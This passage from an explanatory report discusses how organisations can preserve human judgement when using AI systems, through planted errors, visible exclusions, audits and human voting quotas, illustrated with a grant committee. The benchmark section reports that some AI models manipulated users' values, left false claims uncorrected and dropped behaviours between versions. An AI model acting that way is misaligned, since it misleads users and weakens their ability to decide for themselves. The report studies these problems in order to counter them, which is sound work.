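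Mitchell and colleagues also suggest *reasoning probes*, questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?" asked at important moments. The closest evidence comes from Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). In a simulated flight task, people made fewer errors of omission and commission when they expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Requiring the ecologist to write down her reasons might have a similar effect, but only if somebody reads them. She could also avoid thinking about them by asking the AI system to write them.

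Better explanations from the AI are a more popular remedy, but Mitchell and colleagues doubt that they are enough, because people rarely study them closely and may trust a system more just because it provides them. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Providing explanations made no significant difference.

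*Visible exclusions* would show the committee some of the applications that the filter removed, labelled as rejected. Unlike pre-commitment, this addresses agenda control. Suppose that ten of the 190 rejected applications deserved a place on the shortlist. If the members read ten rejected applications at random, they have a 43 per cent chance of finding at least one of these. If they read twenty, the chance is 68 per cent. Reading twenty, at twenty minutes each, takes less than seven hours, a tenth of the time needed to read all 200. The members would learn faster if they sampled mainly from applications just below the cut-off, but they would then miss any that the filter had mistakenly scored very low. These figures are based only on the sampling, and a trial would be needed to show whether members act on what they find.

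Planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, measure attention and may also improve it. In a laboratory study, *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched for objects in cluttered pictures, much as airport security staff do. They missed 7 per cent of the objects when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. Planted errors make bad cases less rare, so a reviewer has more reason to keep looking. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people rarely missed rare objects if they could correct a hasty answer. The foundation could allow similar corrections by holding each payment for a day, during which the chair can withdraw her approval.

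Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring people with planted errors is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge staff. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted errors and miss the real ones.

Regular practice without AI helps people keep their skills, and so their practical control, in later years. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, observed 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking involved, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or noticing that an instrument had failed. A foundation should therefore have its members practise judging whole applications, since checking a few scores would leave out the harder part. The researchers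 didn't assign any pilots to extra practice, so the study can't show how much practice is enough.

Several of the remaining proposals concern working conditions more than the screen:

| Proposal from Mitchell and colleagues | How the foundation could use it |
|---|---|
| Batch review | The chair reviews the contract, bank details and payment together, with every change marked |
| Rotation | Members take turns at checking the system and at reading applications without it |
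| Role separation | The person who approves a payment gains nothing from its going through |
| Aligned incentives | The director stops judging staff by how many contracts they process |
| Checks for a change in style | Someone looks at whether the system's summaries become shorter and more confident as reviewers tire |

Mitchell and colleagues recommend using many such measures together. They point out that breaks, rotation and planted errors don't depend on a tired person noticing that she is tired, which is a good reason to prefer them to training in self-awareness. But nobody has tested all the measures together, and using them would take up some of the time that the organisation bought the AI system to save. Letting members make small adjustments to the system's scores would please them and take less time, but as noted earlier, it can make them feel more in control without changing any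 award.

### Testing the assistant

The designs described so far change what people do, but developers can also change how an AI assistant behaves. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 language models on six behaviours they consider good for users' agency. One AI model wrote 500 test messages for each behaviour, and another scored each reply out of ten, deducting points for faults.

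| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid manipulating values | Puts an odd preference, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a long paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life choice | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for help without being told the answer | 33.5% |
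| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a relationship, such as boyfriend or financial adviser | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out information the model needs | 24.2% |

No developer scored highest on every measure. Anthropic's models had the highest scores overall but the lowest for avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1 per cent. When users asked them to make a major decision, Anthropic's models averaged 59.5 per cent and xAI's 17.8 per cent. Newer models did not always score higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored around 90 per cent for maintaining social boundaries, but its Claude 4 models scored between 12 and 24 per cent. All these models are at least a year old, so the scores are weak evidence about current assistants, but they show that a behaviour can disappear between versions without an announcement.

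To check the scoring, Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people rate 900 of the replies. The AI judge agreed moderately with their average rating (0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Individual raters agreed less with the average of the other raters (only 0.32), which suggests that people disagree about which replies support agency.

This is partly because the six behaviours rest on debatable assumptions. Someone who has thought about a decision for months and wants a straight recommendation may find it patronising if the assistant declines to give one. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge such disagreements and advise developers not to treat the scores as targets. Their tests also cover only single messages in English, so they can't detect influence that builds up over many conversations.

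The benchmark addresses the practical concern for individuals, but only indirectly, because it measures the assistant's behaviour and not its effect on the user. A trial could show whether students learn more when they use an assistant that scores well on "encourage learning". *ComBodied Agents* (2026), a proposal for AI agents that accompany people in daily life, similarly recommends measuring several aspects of agency separately and comparing them with a baseline. For a committee, the most useful of the six behaviours might be asking for clarification, which models performed worst. A filter that asked the members what they meant by "impact" before it scored 200 applications would leave that choice with them.

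### Audits and human quotas

Moon and Boudreaux note that existing AI evaluations cover capabilities, safety and alignment but not structural effects on human decision-making. They recommend testing for the effects described earlier, such as agenda control, and tracking coalitions over time. They also want organisations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making if needed. An organisation could do so only if it had kept human expertise, knowledge of how the institution works, and a way for people to deliberate.

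A foundation could combine these tests in a yearly "agency audit". The audit would record four things relevant to the practical concern: who can settle a vote, what the filter removed, how many planted errors the members caught, and what the last round without AI cost. The foundation could also ask members to rate how much the awards felt like theirs, as long as it reported those ratings separately.

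Organisations have little reason to publish such an audit voluntarily. For *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents of 200 large companies for any acknowledgement of the 24 AI risks in the expert survey described earlier, including loss of human agency. They estimate that 62 per cent of the world's 1,000 largest companies acknowledge none of the 24. Compulsory disclosure can change behaviour in other fields. Saeri and colleagues cite research showing that when the United Kingdom required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut them by about 8 per cent relative to European peers. Emissions are measured in tonnes, but agency has no agreed unit, so companies required to report on agency could choose whichever measure made them look best.

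For high-stakes fields such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure, Moon and Boudreaux suggest requiring a minimum human presence in any coalition that can decide the outcome. This would help if AI systems had votes. The earlier committee, with five humans and two AI systems that always agree, might vote on whether to approve a single project. If approval requires at least three human votes as well as four votes in total, the AI pair's chance of being pivotal falls from 62.5 to 31.25 per cent, and each human's rises from 25 to 31.25 per cent. The pair can no longer get a project approved with the support of only two humans, but it can still join two humans to block a project that the other three want.

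A quota is much less effective if the AI system only advises. The five members described earlier, who each follow its recommendation nine times in ten, satisfy any human quota, but the recommended project still nearly always wins. Adding members who behave the same way makes the problem slightly worse, because the recommended project's chance of winning rises from 99.1 per cent with five members to 99.9 per cent with nine.

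The committee needs a minimum number of *independent* judgements. Suppose some members read the finalists' original applications and vote before they see the recommendation, and these members are right 60 per cent of the time. The other members still follow the recommendation with probability 0.9, and the recommendation is right 90 per cent of the time.

| Members who vote before seeing the recommendation | How much the recommendation changes the better project's chance of winning | Better project wins |
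|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3 percentage points | 89.3% |
| One | 94.4 points | 88.2% |
| Two | 83.2 points | 86.0% |
| Three | 57.6 points | 81.9% |
| Four | 27.6 points | 75.9% |
| All five | 0 points | 68.3% |

(These figures are calculations for two finalists and assume that the members' errors are independent.)

Because the system is this much more accurate than the members, each independent vote makes the better project less likely to win. Having three members vote first would reduce the recommendation's influence by about two fifths, but the better project would lose about seven more times in every hundred. If the members were as accurate as the system, they could vote first without making the awards worse.
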